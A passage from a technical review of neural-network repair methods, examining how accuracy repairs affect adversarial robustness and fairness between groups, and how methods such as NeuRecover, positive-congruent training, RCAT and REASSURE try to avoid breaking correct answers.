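| Gowal70 | 88.7 → 90.9 | 66.1 → 68.0 | 71.9 → 74.3 |
| Gowal28 | 87.5 → 91.6 | 63.4 → 53.4 | 69.6 → 75.2 |

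(The paper gives the Carmon classifier's starting accuracy as 89.7 percent elsewhere, which would make its gain larger.)

All five robust networks became more accurate on ordinary and corrupted pictures, but four lost between 10 and 53 percentage points of robust accuracy. A developer who checked only the first and last columns would have thought the Carmon classifier had improved a lot. The drops are far larger than the variation between runs. Ghamizi and colleagues ran their experiments five times and found a standard deviation below 1 percent.

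Robustness probably falls because the training objective changes. Adversarial training optimizes a network to classify attacked pictures correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning does not. When Ghamizi and colleagues included attacked pictures in the fine-tuning, the Carmon classifier kept 57.8 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but the Rebuffi classifier still fell to 54.5 percent, so the remedy was incomplete.

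This experiment is close to the continued-training control that the sixteen-method study lacks. It didn't target particular failures, and a method that changes ten weights may well reduce robustness less than 40 passes of training over the whole network. But several model-level repairs end with this kind of fine-tuning, so anyone who repairs an adversarially trained network that way should expect it to become less robust unless tests with a strong attack show otherwise.

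Choosing different pictures for fine-tuning changed the result, but not reliably. In one variant, Ghamizi and colleagues replaced half of the training set with pictures chosen for how many neurons they activate. The Carmon classifier was then still 57.2 percent accurate under AutoAttack, but only 89.8 percent accurate on ordinary pictures, compared with 95.0 percent after plain fine-tuning. The same variant halved the Rebuffi classifier's robust accuracy.

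### Why a repair can help in fog and not under attack

Two research groups report that their repairs improve robustness to natural corruptions. One of them, Yu et al., tested DeepRepair on fifteen corruptions and reports large improvements, as well as better accuracy on clean pictures. You et al. later repaired networks with DeepRepair and then attacked them. The attack success rate was slightly higher than before repair on two data sets and slightly lower on three, and no change exceeded 4 percent of the starting value.

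The other method, ArchRepair, looks for the block of layers most responsible for the failures, then searches for new weights and new operations in that block, such as a different kind of filter. Qi and colleagues call the way it finds the block "adversarial-aware", but it uses the gradient on ordinary failing pictures, and they report no results under attack.

Qi and colleagues used ArchRepair to repair a network separately for each of fifteen image corruptions, using 1,000 failures each time. On CIFAR10, accuracy improved for 14 of the 15 corruptions and fell by 0.8 points for JPEG compression. It rose from 61.5 to 77.5 percent on pictures with random noise, from 58.7 to 79.0 percent on those with altered contrast, and from 73.5 to 79.9 percent on those with fog. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet pictures, accuracy improved for 13 corruptions and fell for snow and one type of noise. Qi and colleagues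 conclude that ArchRepair doesn't harm robustness, which holds in all but these three cases.

Qi and colleagues took the 1,000 failures from the test set and left them out of the final test. Removing only wrong answers raises any network's score, even without a repair. The effect is small for corrupted CIFAR10 pictures, because there are 50,000 for each corruption. An unrepaired network that scored 61.5 percent on noisy pictures would now score about 62.7. The effect is larger for clean pictures, because there are only 10,000 in the test set. A network that got 85 percent of them right would score 94.4 percent once 1,000 of its 1,500 errors were removed, which is more than any repaired network achieved. Qi and colleagues don't make clear which pictures the original score of 85 percent refers to, so their gains on corrupted pictures are more trustworthy than their gains on clean ones.

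These gains are compatible with no improvement under attack, or even with a loss. Take two classifiers that label a picture positive when their score is above zero. The first uses the value of one pixel, which is 10 in a typical positive picture. The second averages 100 pixels, each of which has the value 2, so its score is 2. Now add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every pixel:

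| | Score | Standard deviation of score in noise | Errors in noise | Change per pixel that an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 10 | 5 | 2.3% | 10 |
| Average of 100 pixels | 2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 2 |

Averaging cancels out random noise, because some pixels go up while others go down, but it doesn't cancel an attack that lowers every pixel at once. A repair that turned the first classifier into the second would make it far more reliable in noise but five times easier to attack.

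The adversarially trained networks follow this pattern. Fine-tuning made the Carmon classifier about 4 points more accurate on corrupted pictures but 53 points less accurate under AutoAttack. DeepRepair and ArchRepair may or may not do the same to a robust network.

### Does accuracy have to cost robustness?

Some theorists have argued that accuracy and robustness must conflict. If they are right, a repair that improves accuracy would tend to make a network less robust, however carefully the developer designed the repair.

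Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known argument in 2018, using an artificial task much like the example above. Each input contains many weak clues and one strong clue, a number that is +1 or −1 and matches the true label 95 percent of the time. Suppose there are 900 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 percent of the time.

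An attacker who can shift every number by 0.2 turns an average of +0.1 into −0.1, and a classifier that uses the weak clues now gets almost everything wrong. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong clue. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is therefore 95 percent accurate with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this conflict. For these numbers, their limit is

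robust accuracy ≤ 0.95 / 0.05 × (1 − accuracy) = 19 × (1 − accuracy)

so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack.

The classifier that uses only the strong clue fails on the 5 percent of inputs where that clue is misleading. A repair could correct most of these errors only by making the classifier rely on the weak clues, which would raise accuracy from 95 to 99 percent and cut robust accuracy from 95 to 19 percent or less. Something similar may have happened to the fine-tuned Carmon classifier, if ordinary training made it use faint patterns that adversarial training had made it ignore, but Ghamizi and colleagues didn't test this.

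Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) separated the two ways in which a classifier can fail under attack. It may already be wrong, or it may be right but close enough to the boundary for the attack to succeed:

robust accuracy = accuracy − share of inputs that are right but open to attack

Before fine-tuning, the Engstrom classifier was correct but vulnerable to attack on 37.7 percent of the images (87.0 percent accuracy minus 49.3 percent robust accuracy). After fine-tuning, this share was 62.8 percent (93.5 minus 30.7). Accuracy rose by 6.5 points, but the share of correct but vulnerable answers rose by 25.1 points, so robust accuracy fell by 18.6 points. A repair that corrected errors without moving the decision boundary closer to other inputs would increase both kinds of accuracy, so the formula doesn't make this outcome inevitable.

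The main reply to the theory is that real pictures may not resemble the artificial task. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the conflict is avoidable if inputs from different classes are far enough apart. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most r, and any two pictures with different labels differ by more than 2r in at least one pixel, then a classifier could label every altered picture correctly by matching it to the nearest original. This works because the altered picture is within r of its own original and more than r away from any picture of another class. Yang and colleagues measured these distances in several image collections. In CIFAR10, the closest training pictures with different labels were about 0.21 apart, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031.

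Their result shows that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such pictures, but not that training will find one. A rule that compares each new picture with known ones also works only if the known pictures predict the labels of new ones well, and achieving that is the hard part of image classification. In practice, adversarially trained networks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, but the gap can vary, and better data and training can improve both accuracy and robustness. Among the networks that Ghamizi and colleagues tested, the Rebuffi classifier began with higher accuracy than the Engstrom one and was also 17 points more accurate under AutoAttack.

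The theory is less informative about small repairs, because a limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to the best possible classifiers for a task. A network that needs repair is usually well short of that limit, so it may have room to improve in both accuracy and robustness. For example, ordinary fine-tuning raised the Gowal70 classifier's accuracy by 2.2 points and its robust accuracy by 1.9.

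Accuracy and robustness can also conflict in a repair long before any theoretical limit is reached, because the repair may change only a few weights and must meet several goals with them. NNrepair, which solves for new weights in a single layer, can be used to correct a network's errors on attacked inputs while preserving its answers on ordinary ones. In *NNrepair*, as the number of ordinary inputs used in the repair increased, the repaired network's accuracy on attacked inputs tended to fall. This could happen even if a network with different weights throughout would easily meet both goals.

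## Do accuracy repairs make a model less fair?

In most of the published tests, accuracy repairs left the gap between groups roughly unchanged, but the evidence is thin. Of the five data sets that You and colleagues used, they measured fairness on only two, and only one of those, the UTKFace photographs, shows people, grouped by race. The other, CIFAR10S, contains colour and grey pictures of objects, and the grey ones stand in for a disadvantaged group.

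The gap in CIFAR10S is artificial. Zeyu Wang and colleagues designed the dataset in 2020. In five of its ten classes, 95 percent of the training pictures are in colour, and in the other five, 95 percent are grey. A network trained on them can use colour as a clue to the class, and then does badly on grey pictures from the mostly colour classes. This is probably why AAOD, the average gap in true- and false-positive rates, was 0.3188 on CIFAR10S before any repair and 0.0202 on the faces.

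### Fourteen methods on two data sets

REASSURE and VERE couldn't run on either data set. The table shows how much the other fourteen methods changed AAOD. A plus sign means the gap widened, and a dash means no usable result.

| Method | Faces (0.0202 before) | CIFAR10S (0.3188 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Apricot | −0.0062 | −0.0024 |
| Editable Training | – | −0.0042 |
| FSGMix | +0.0028 | +0.0011 |
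| DeepRepair | −0.0029 | −0.0001 |
| HUDD | −0.0048 | +0.0223 |
| HybridRepair | −0.0007 | −0.0065 |
| 3M-DNN | +0.0089 | +0.0001 |
| Arachne | +0.0023 | −0.0008 |
| CARE | −0.0008 | −0.0008 |
| NeuRecover | −0.0003 | – |
| I-REPAIR | +0.0018 | −0.0029 |
| DISTRREP | – | −0.0080 |
| GenMuNN | 0 | 0 |
| INNER | −0.0068 | −0.0262 |

The gap widened for 4 of the 12 methods that worked on the faces and for 3 of the 13 that worked on CIFAR10S. On the faces, 3M-DNN widened it the most, by 44.06 percent, and INNER narrowed it the most, by 33.66 percent, but both changes amount to less than one percentage point.

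You et al. conclude that current methods "generally minimally impact fairness". This describes the average well, since the mean change was −0.0006 on the faces and −0.0022 on CIFAR10S, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of any single repair. On CIFAR10S, INNER narrowed the gap by 2.6 points, while HUDD, which had the largest accuracy gain there, widened it by 2.2.

### Which changes could be chance?

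On the faces, even the two extreme results could have come about without any tendency to favour one group. INNER corrected about 24 photographs in the test set and broke about 28. Suppose that AAOD depends only on the labels and that the groups and classes are equal in size. Each changed answer then moves AAOD up or down by about 0.001. If the 52 changes fell on the two groups at random, most of their effects would cancel, and the typical net shift would be

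√52 × 0.001 ≈ 0.007

which is about the size of INNER's improvement. 3M-DNN broke 64 photographs, so the same calculation gives a typical shift of at least 0.008, and the actual one was 0.0089.

The three runs of each method gave similar results, but all the runs started from the same classifier and used the same test photographs. Their agreement therefore can't show whether the method would shift the gap in the same direction on other faces.

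Chance is much less likely to explain the large changes on CIFAR10S, because the test set is bigger and AAOD is an average over ten classes. With about 500 test pictures per group in each class, one changed answer moves AAOD by roughly 0.0001. INNER broke about 960 answers. Even if it corrected as many, random changes would typically shift AAOD by only about 0.004, compared with the measured 0.026. HUDD's increase is also well above what random changes would typically produce. So a repair can change a gap between groups in either direction, though the clear cases involve colour and grey pictures rather than people.

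### From results to recommendations

You and colleagues use statistical tests to sort the methods into ranked groups, and they place HUDD in the best group for fairness even though it caused the largest increase in AAOD in the whole comparison. The ranking largely follows the mean of each method's percentage changes on the two data sets. HUDD's 23.76 percent improvement on the faces therefore outweighs its 6.99 percent worsening on CIFAR10S, although the worsening was more than four times as large in absolute terms.

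Their advice to developers has similar problems. They recommend INNER for fairness-sensitive tasks, such as assessing credit risk or screening job applicants, and suggest it does well because it makes the network represent each class properly in its hidden layers. They didn't test this explanation or try INNER on those tasks. INNER also broke about 15 percent of the previously correct answers on CIFAR10S. They advise against layer-level methods because of 3M-DNN's result on the faces, but 3M-DNN left AAOD almost unchanged on CIFAR10S.

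They also tell developers to avoid DISTRREP, a method that prioritizes the riskiest kinds of mistake, in "fairness-sensitive scenarios like UTKFace". They never ran DISTRREP on UTKFace, because the method needs some classes to matter more than others. On CIFAR10S, DISTRREP narrowed the gap more than any other method except INNER. They probably meant to warn against 3M-DNN, which their summary of the fairness results singles out.

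All six neuron-level methods that worked on CIFAR10S narrowed the gap or left it unchanged. You et al. attribute this to how few neurons these methods change in a complex network. On the faces, Arachne and I-REPAIR widened the gap, but by less than the standard deviation across their runs.

### FairFLRep: choosing weights by group

An accuracy repair changes the fairness gap between groups only as a side effect. *FairFLRep* aims to close that gap, but its experiments include for comparison a version of Arachne that optimizes for correct answers without regard to group, so they also provide evidence about how accuracy repairs affect fairness.

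Openja and colleagues built FairFLRep on Arachne's two steps, which are to find a few suspect weights and then search for better values. The difference begins with how it chooses the weights. It first splits the repair set by group and by whether the classifier was right. In their small example, a gender classifier is wrong about 3 of 5 women and 1 of 5 men. They define two measures of bias through several intermediate steps, but the formulas reduce to simple ratios:

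bias in wrong answers = women's error rate / men's error rate = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

bias in right answers = men's accuracy / women's accuracy = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2

FairFLRep then computes Arachne's two quantities, gradient loss and forward impact, for each weight in the last layer. It does this separately for the wrong and right answers about women and about men. Write g for either quantity. The weight's score is

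3 × g(women, wrong) / (1 + g(men, wrong)) − 2 × g(women, right) / (1 + g(men, right))

For example, if the four values of g for a weight are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, in the order of the formula, its score is 3 × 0.9 / 1.2 − 2 × 0.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1. The score is high when the weight matters a lot for the errors about women and little for the errors about men or the correct answers about women. FairFLRep computes one score per weight for each of the two quantities and uses both scores to select weights as Arachne does.

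The last denominator, in the second half of the formula, slightly raises the scores of weights that matter for right answers about men, because the more a weight matters, the less the formula subtracts. Changing those weights puts the right answers at risk. Openja and colleagues write that weights with a high impact on the favoured group score low, but this is true only of the first half of the formula.

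When the group differs from the label, as when a gender classifier may treat races differently, FairFLRep compares the races within each gender instead.

### An objective without accuracy

The search for new values uses particle swarm optimisation. Like Arachne's search, it starts with 100 candidate lists of weights, but it repeatedly moves each candidate towards both its own best version so far and the best version of any candidate.

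The developer picks one fairness metric as the objective: the gap in true-positive rates, the gap in false-positive rates, statistical parity difference or disparate impact. The method recalculates which group is worse off for each candidate, because a repair can overshoot and reverse the gap.

The objective doesn't include accuracy, so in principle the search could reward a classifier that labelled every face male, since it would have no gap between races on any of the four metrics. Changing only a few weights in one layer makes such an extreme result less likely, but Openja and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may make correct answers wrong.

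### Testing FairFLRep against Arachne

The researchers ran 21 experiments, repeating each 30 times. Fourteen used image classifiers that predict gender from photographs in the FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) datasets. Eight of these also used gender to define the groups, and the other six used race or age band. The remaining seven experiments used tables of personal records to predict exam results, reoffending, high income or use of medical care.

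In these experiments, Openja and colleagues gave Arachne only failures from the disadvantaged group, as its designers advise for fairness problems, whereas an ordinary accuracy repair would use failures from everyone. They also tested a hybrid, FairArachne, which chooses which weights to change as Arachne does but searches for their new values with FairFLRep's fairness objective.

The table shows how many comparisons FairFLRep won, tied and lost, in that order. Each experiment has four comparisons, one per fairness metric. A win or loss requires a statistically significant difference that isn't negligible in size.

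| Task | Fairness, against Arachne | Accuracy, against Arachne | Fairness, against FairArachne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender is label and group | 29 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 3 / 19 | 7 / 23 / 2 |
| Faces, groups are races or ages | 23 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 3 / 11 | 11 / 11 / 2 |
| Personal records | 26 / 2 / 0 | at least 14 losses | 18 / 9 / 1 |

(For the personal records, the paper's text mentions 10 losses on accuracy against Arachne, but its detailed results contain at least 14.)

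FairFLRep was almost always fairer than Arachne and often less accurate. The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the data. When gender was both the label and the group, FairFLRep was less accurate than Arachne in all 16 comparisons on UTKFace and LFW but in none of the eight on CelebA. With the larger of the two networks on FairFace, it was both fairer and more accurate than Arachne under all four metrics, so a fairer repair doesn't have to be less accurate.

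In the last column, FairArachne did about as well as FairFLRep in 23 of 32 comparisons on the gender task, although it chose its weights without FairFLRep's scoring formula. So most of the gain over Arachne on that task seems to come from the second step, the search. Arachne's search uses a different algorithm and a different objective, but the objective is the more likely reason for the gain. The choice of weights mattered more when the group and the label were different, particularly on the personal records.

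### When Arachne left a model less fair

Arachne often raised overall accuracy but sometimes made the model less fair. Openja and colleagues report this loss of fairness mainly for the smaller network on FairFace and CelebA. It also occurred in some of the reoffending and medical data when fairness was measured across racial groups.

Some of the FairFace models that Arachne repaired had disparate-impact values of 0.24 to 0.4. These values measure the distance from a perfect ratio of 1, so zero is fair and anything above 0.2 fails the 80 percent rule. The original models may already have been above 0.2, so the comparisons with them are better evidence that Arachne did harm than this range alone.

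These figures are hard to interpret because the usual formulas give misleading results when gender is both the label and the group. A perfect gender classifier would label every man "male" and no woman "male", so its disparate impact would be zero, the worst possible ratio. The researchers presumably compared the shares of women and men that the classifier labelled correctly. If so, a value of 0.4 means one gender's accuracy was 60 percent of the other's.

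A repair aimed at the disadvantaged group's errors can make the model less fair. Openja and colleagues attribute this to Arachne's emphasis on accuracy. The repair may also overshoot. In a gender classifier, correcting errors on women misclassified as men shifts the boundary so that more faces are labeled female, including some men's faces. If the shift is large enough, men become the group with the higher error rate. Arachne's objective has no term to stop the search when the two error rates are equal.

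These results show that targeting one group's failures doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. They don't show how often an ordinary accuracy repair, which targets failures from both groups, would widen the gap. The only direct evidence on that is the comparison by You and colleagues, in which ordinary Arachne repairs changed AAOD very little.

### Who pays for a smaller gap?

Sohn and colleagues, who designed Arachne, had already used it to reduce bias in a gender classifier, with a better result. They trained the classifier on LFW, where only 22.41 percent of the photographs show women. They repaired it using 18 photographs of women it had labelled as men and all the photographs in the repair data that it had labelled correctly. After experimenting, they set α, the weight on correcting failures, to 2 instead of the usual 10. They suspect that the smaller value worked better because a large one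 is more likely to cause overfitting when there are only two classes.

The error rates on separate test photographs, averaged over 30 repairs, were:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 13.2% | 2.7% | 10.5 points |
| After repair | 11.5% | 5.6% | 5.9 points |

(The paper's introduction gives a slightly larger gain for women, from 86.8 to 88.8 percent accuracy.)

The gap between the error rates for women and men shrank by 4.6 percentage points, so Arachne can reduce a bias when its users target it. But only 1.7 of those points came from fewer errors on women. The other 2.9 came from more errors on men, whose error rate doubled. The test set had roughly 660 photographs. If its proportions matched the whole collection, about 148 of them showed women, and the repair removed a net two or three errors on women and added a net 15 on men. Overall error would then have risen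 from about 5.1 to 6.9 percent.

Sohn and colleagues accept this kind of loss. They argue that a developer may need to rebalance a model quickly even if its overall accuracy falls, and that Arachne can do this without new training data. Their argument is reasonable when errors on women do much more harm than errors on men. It is harder to defend when both kinds of error do similar harm, because six people lose a right answer for each person who gains one.

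A developer could also rebalance a two-class model without a repair method, by changing the score at which it switches from "male" to "female". This takes seconds and likewise reduces errors on one gender while adding errors on the other. Neither Sohn and colleagues nor Openja and colleagues compared their method with this adjustment, so it isn't clear how much either method improves on it in the gender tasks. When the groups are races, a single new threshold is less targeted because it changes labels for both races at once.

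A metric such as AAOD improves when the gap between groups closes, whether one group did better or the other did worse. You et al. don't report accuracy by group, so INNER's improvement on CIFAR10S could have happened either way. Openja et al. do, and in one of their examples the larger network was right for about 70 percent of women and 72 percent of men after repair with FairFLRep. Those rates are nearly equal, but they are low for a task where guessing would be right about half the time.

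Even accuracy by group is a net figure, and none of these three studies counts the corrected and broken answers within each group.

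## Can a repair be made without side effects?

A repair that changes nothing has no side effects, so a method should be judged by how many failures it corrects while keeping the model's other behaviour intact. None of the methods below corrects many failures while preserving everything else. Several break far fewer right answers than ordinary retraining does, but they usually correct fewer failures too. Some protect one property at the expense of another.

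### Giving right answers more protection

A repair's objective affects how many correct answers it breaks, so one remedy is to change the objective. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2022) does this and also changes how a neuron-level repair selects the weights to modify. The method uses a saved copy of the network from late in its training.

NeuRecover compares the final network with a copy saved one pass through the training data earlier. Some inputs have regressed, meaning that the copy got them right and the final network gets them wrong. Others have improved. The method looks for weights that changed a lot during the last pass and strongly affect the network's output on the regressed inputs but not on the improved ones. Tokui and colleagues assume that an answer the network recently had right should be easy to recover.

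A search then looks for new values that maximize

fitness = (share of failures corrected + 1) / (loss on failures + 1) + α × (share of right answers kept + 1) / (loss on right answers + 1)

The second half of the formula covers a sample of correct answers. NeuRecover picks those with the largest errors, which should be closest to the decision boundary and so the easiest to break.

Tokui and colleagues tested the objective separately by running the same method with an early version of Arachne's fitness function. On one network trained on CIFAR10, Arachne's function corrected 37.5 percent of the failures but broke 18.7 percent of the right answers, and accuracy fell by 8 percentage points. NeuRecover's function corrected 16.7 percent and broke 4.1 percent, and accuracy barely changed. Leaving out the weights that mattered for improved inputs also lowered the break rate in seven of nine combinations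 of network and data set.

NeuRecover did best at correcting one specific kind of mistake. The table shows the approximate results of an attempt to stop the same CIFAR10 network from mistaking cats for dogs:

| Method | Targeted failures corrected | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 of 339 | 40 of 8,088 | +0.3 points |
| Arachne (early version) | 113 of 339 | 301 of 8,088 | −1.0 points |
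| Retraining | 59 of 339 | 400 of 8,088 | +1.2 points |

(All three also corrected some failures that they weren't aimed at, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.)

Across six tests of this kind, NeuRecover broke 0.2 to 2.0 percent of the right answers, compared with 2.3 to 12.7 percent for retraining. But it corrected only 2 to 12 percent of the targeted failures, compared with 9 to 36 percent for retraining. When the goal was to correct failures of any kind, retraining raised accuracy in all nine combinations, while NeuRecover lowered it in seven.

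NeuRecover may no longer have an advantage over Arachne. In the sixteen-method comparison by You and colleagues, NeuRecover had a higher NFR than Arachne on all three data sets where both ran: 1.38 against 0.41 percent on MNIST, 0.96 against 0.17 percent on the faces, and 1.37 against 0.75 percent on CIFAR10. The results probably differ because the two studies used different versions of Arachne. Tokui and colleagues had to rebuild an early version from its description. That version chose weights using only the failures, while the later one also uses correct answers.

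### What happened when Fujitsu allowed no new errors

NeuRecover needs a copy of the network saved during training, which developers don't always keep. Nakagawa and colleagues had none for Fujitsu's car classifier, so they used a simplified version called NeuRecoverLite. It chooses weights that strongly affect the failures but not the correct answers. Half the candidates in its search start from the original weights, which makes new errors less likely.

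The classifier sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. Nakagawa and colleagues divided 10,186 pictures into training, validation, repair and test sets. They attempted three repairs, one targeting partly hidden cars and another cars seen from the front or back. The third also targeted front and back views, but in a simulation where such views were rare during training and became common later.

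One version of their objective was

fitness = share of failures corrected + α × share of right answers kept + 0.25 × loss term

The loss term is meant to reward progress on failures the candidate hasn't yet corrected. (The printed formula divides the new loss by the old one, which would reward a higher loss, so the fraction is probably upside down.) A stricter option sets the fitness to zero if the candidate breaks any of the sampled right answers.

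The researchers tuned the method by hand, running each of 66 settings ten times. With α raised from 4 to 6, the method broke fewer right answers but also made fewer repairs. For front and back views, they found settings that broke no right answers in the targeted class, but accuracy improved only a little, and even less in the simulation where those views became more common. For partly hidden cars, they couldn't avoid new errors, perhaps because objects can hide a car in so many ways.

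When the repair had to preserve every correct answer in both the training and the test data, it fixed very few failures, "e.g., 0 or 1". In some runs, the weights hardly changed.

Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the sample of protected right answers from 500 to 1,000, expecting fewer new errors, but got more. They attribute this to the formula's use of the share of answers kept. With the weight α set to 6, the penalty for breaking one answer is 6/500 = 0.012 in a sample of 500 but only 0.006 in a sample of 1,000. The value of correcting a failure stays the same, so the search is more likely to accept repairs that break answers. Raising α to 12 would have restored the original penalty.

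Even the strict option protects only the sample. If a repair broke one in every thousand right answers, 500 randomly chosen ones would all survive about 61 percent of the time (0.999^500). The real risk of missing this damage is higher, because the search selects weights that keep those 500 answers.

The objective also gives every correction equal weight, so the search tends to fix failures that are easy to correct or that resemble many others. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that this can leave rare but important failures unrepaired.

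The Fujitsu case is the most direct test on a company's own data of a strict requirement against side effects, and repair fixed almost nothing under that requirement. This doesn't prove that a useful repair must break something. The settings described in detail changed between 16 and 309 weights, and a method that could change more weights might have found a better solution.

### Staying close to the old model

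Developers can also let the whole network change but penalize it for giving different outputs from the old one. Yan and colleagues call their version positive-congruent training. Its most effective loss, focal distillation, adds a penalty for each training picture:

loss = ordinary loss + weight × ½ × (squared distance between the new and old scores)

In the main experiments, the weight was 6 for pictures the old model got right and 1 for those it got wrong. Training therefore pushes the new model more strongly to copy the old one's right answers than its mistakes.

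The table shows what this did on ImageNet when the old model was ResNet-18, a small network with an error rate of 30.24 percent. The positive flip rates follow from the other figures by the flip identity.

| New model | NFR | Positive flip rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 6.44% | 6.39% | 30.29% |
| ResNet-18, focal distillation | 2.35% | 2.12% | 30.47% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.89% | 9.28% | 25.85% |
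| ResNet-50, focal distillation | 2.92% | 6.63% | 26.53% |

Focal distillation greatly reduced the number of right answers that became wrong, but it reduced the number of wrong answers that became right at least as much. For every 1,000 pictures, the larger network lost about 20 fewer right answers and corrected about 27 fewer wrong ones. The penalty mostly made the new model more like the old one, including in its mistakes. A developer might accept this when new errors are much more harmful than old ones.

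Copying only the old model's right answers worked less well. When Yan and colleagues set the weight to zero for pictures that the old model got wrong, the NFR for ResNet-18 was 5.25 percent. They suggest that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the pictures to reproduce its right answers. Favouring the right answers too strongly also failed. With a weight of 21 for pictures the old model got right and 1 for the others, the NFR was 6.94 percent, higher than with no penalty.

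Yan and colleagues got an even lower NFR, 1.70 percent, by replacing both the old and the new model with ensembles of 16 networks whose scores they averaged. This didn't raise the error rate, but each prediction took 16 times as much computation. *ELODI* (2022) avoids this extra computation by training a single network to imitate an ensemble, with a penalty that applies only to the classes with the highest scores. The paper also reports that the negative flips an ensemble removes are typically not close to the decision boundary. A slight shift in the boundary therefore explains only some of the flips that occur when a new model replaces an old one.

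Weight interpolation is simpler, because it takes place after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, fine-tuned an old text classifier on a larger data set and then mixed the old and new weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

They tested this on requests to a virtual assistant, banking questions and news articles. When they trained the new model in the usual way, starting from a general-purpose language model, its NFR was 3.0 to 3.4 percent. Starting from the old classifier reduced this to 1.6 to 2.8 percent, and mixing the weights reduced it to 0.8 to 1.5 percent. Compared with the usual training, accuracy was the same on two data sets and 0.7 points lower on the banking questions. The final model is no slower than the old one.

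These groups tested updates with new data or a new network, and interpolation may work less well for a repair. In the classifier with two weights, a repair from (1, 0) to about (0.929, 0.282) corrected F = (−0.5, 2) and broke Q = (0.4, −2). Halfway between the two sets of weights, Q has a score of about 0.10 and is right again, but F has a score of −0.20 and is wrong again. Interpolation can help only if the new errors disappear before the corrections do as the weights move back toward their old values. There are more ways for this to happen in a large network, and a developer could easily check for it after any repair that starts from the old weights.

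### Protecting robustness as well

Methods that preserve correct predictions on ordinary images can greatly reduce robustness. Angioni and colleagues applied positive-congruent training to classifiers trained to resist attacks. In one update, it reduced the negative flip rate (NFR) from 3.27 to 1.12 percent compared with simply switching to the new model. But robust error rose from 40.65 to 84.05 percent, and the rate of robustness negative flips (RNFs) from 5.25 to 40.35 percent.

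Their alternative is robustness-congruent adversarial training, or RCAT. It involves the old model, a more robust model that is due to replace it (the source), and the model in training, which starts as a copy of the source. For each training picture, an attack looks for the small change that makes the following loss as large as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed picture:

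loss = γ × ordinary loss + α × distance from the source's scores + β × distance from the old model's scores, if the old model is right

The ordinary loss rewards the correct label despite the attack. The α term keeps the model close to the source to preserve the source's accuracy and robustness. The β term applies only if the old model classifies the changed picture correctly, and it rewards the new model for doing the same. The three constants add up to 1. Angioni and colleagues set γ, the weight on the ordinary loss, to only 0.05 or 0.1, so most of the weight was on imitating the two existing models.

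They tested RCAT on ten updates between published CIFAR10 classifiers, choosing the ones with the highest RNF rates among those where the new model was both more accurate and more robust. The table shows the averages:

| Method | NFR | RNF rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the new model | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Positive-congruent training | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| RCAT | 1.9% | 4.7% |

RCAT reduced ordinary negative flips by about a third, but on average it barely reduced RNFs. The RNF rate fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points, or about four of the 2,000 test pictures, and it rose in three of the ten updates. RCAT's main achievement was reducing ordinary flips without the heavy loss of robustness that positive-congruent training caused. With RCAT, robust error rose by only 0.29 points on average.

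Angioni and colleagues also proved that training with such a constraint still approaches the best model that satisfies it as the amount of data grows, and in the general case does so no more slowly. This long-run result doesn't limit the number of flips with a particular training set.

They didn't test RCAT on repairs. A developer could try it by treating the unrepaired network as the old model and the repaired one as the source. This makes sense mainly if the unrepaired network is already robust, since otherwise the β term has few successes to preserve.

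### What a proof covers

Some methods are mathematically proven to limit what a repair can change. REASSURE (Fu and Li, 2021) repairs networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into many regions, and within each region its scores follow a single linear formula.

REASSURE finds the region that contains a failing input and calculates a linear correction to the scores there. It then builds a small network, called a support network, that applies the correction only inside that region. The repaired model adds the correction to the original network's output, so the original weights stay the same.

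Minimality means that, among linear corrections that make the whole region behave as required, REASSURE chooses the one with the smallest maximum change to the scores. Locality means that the correction fades to zero within a narrow border around the region, and the developer can make this border narrower. Inputs beyond the border keep exactly the same scores as before. This guarantee is much stronger than a low NFR on a test set, because it also covers untested inputs.

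Inside the region, though, the repair can still break right answers, and near the region it can reduce robustness. Suppose a classifier takes a single number and labels everything from 0 to 10 "positive". The input 2.5 should be negative, and it lies in a region that runs from 2 to 3. After the patch, the classifier labels that whole region "negative":

| Input (true label) | Before the patch | After the patch |
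|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (negative) | wrong | right |
| 2.2 (positive) | right | wrong |
| 1.9 (positive) | right, and withstands shifts of 0.2 | right, but a shift of 0.2 causes an error |
| 1.5 (positive) | right, and withstands shifts of 0.2 | unchanged |

The input 1.9 lies outside the patch and keeps its score, but an attacker can now move it to 2.1, where the label is different. An input is certain to keep its old robustness only if every point the attacker can move it to also lies outside the patch and its border.

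In tests by You and colleagues, REASSURE broke 0.14 percent of the MNIST test images, or about seven, but the attack success rate rose by a tenth. That rise is surprisingly large for such local changes, though differences between measurements may explain part of it. The method also has practical drawbacks. Each patch adds neurons to the network, and large networks have so many regions that patching one may correct few failures beyond those the developer already knows about.

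Architecture-preserving provable repair (APRNN), which Tao and colleagues presented in 2023, changes existing weights and adds no neurons. A developer specifies a set of inputs by its corners, and the method solves for weights that give every input in that set an acceptable output. Checking the corners is enough if the network is linear over the set. For example, the score halfway between two corners is then the average of their scores, so it is above zero if both of theirs are.

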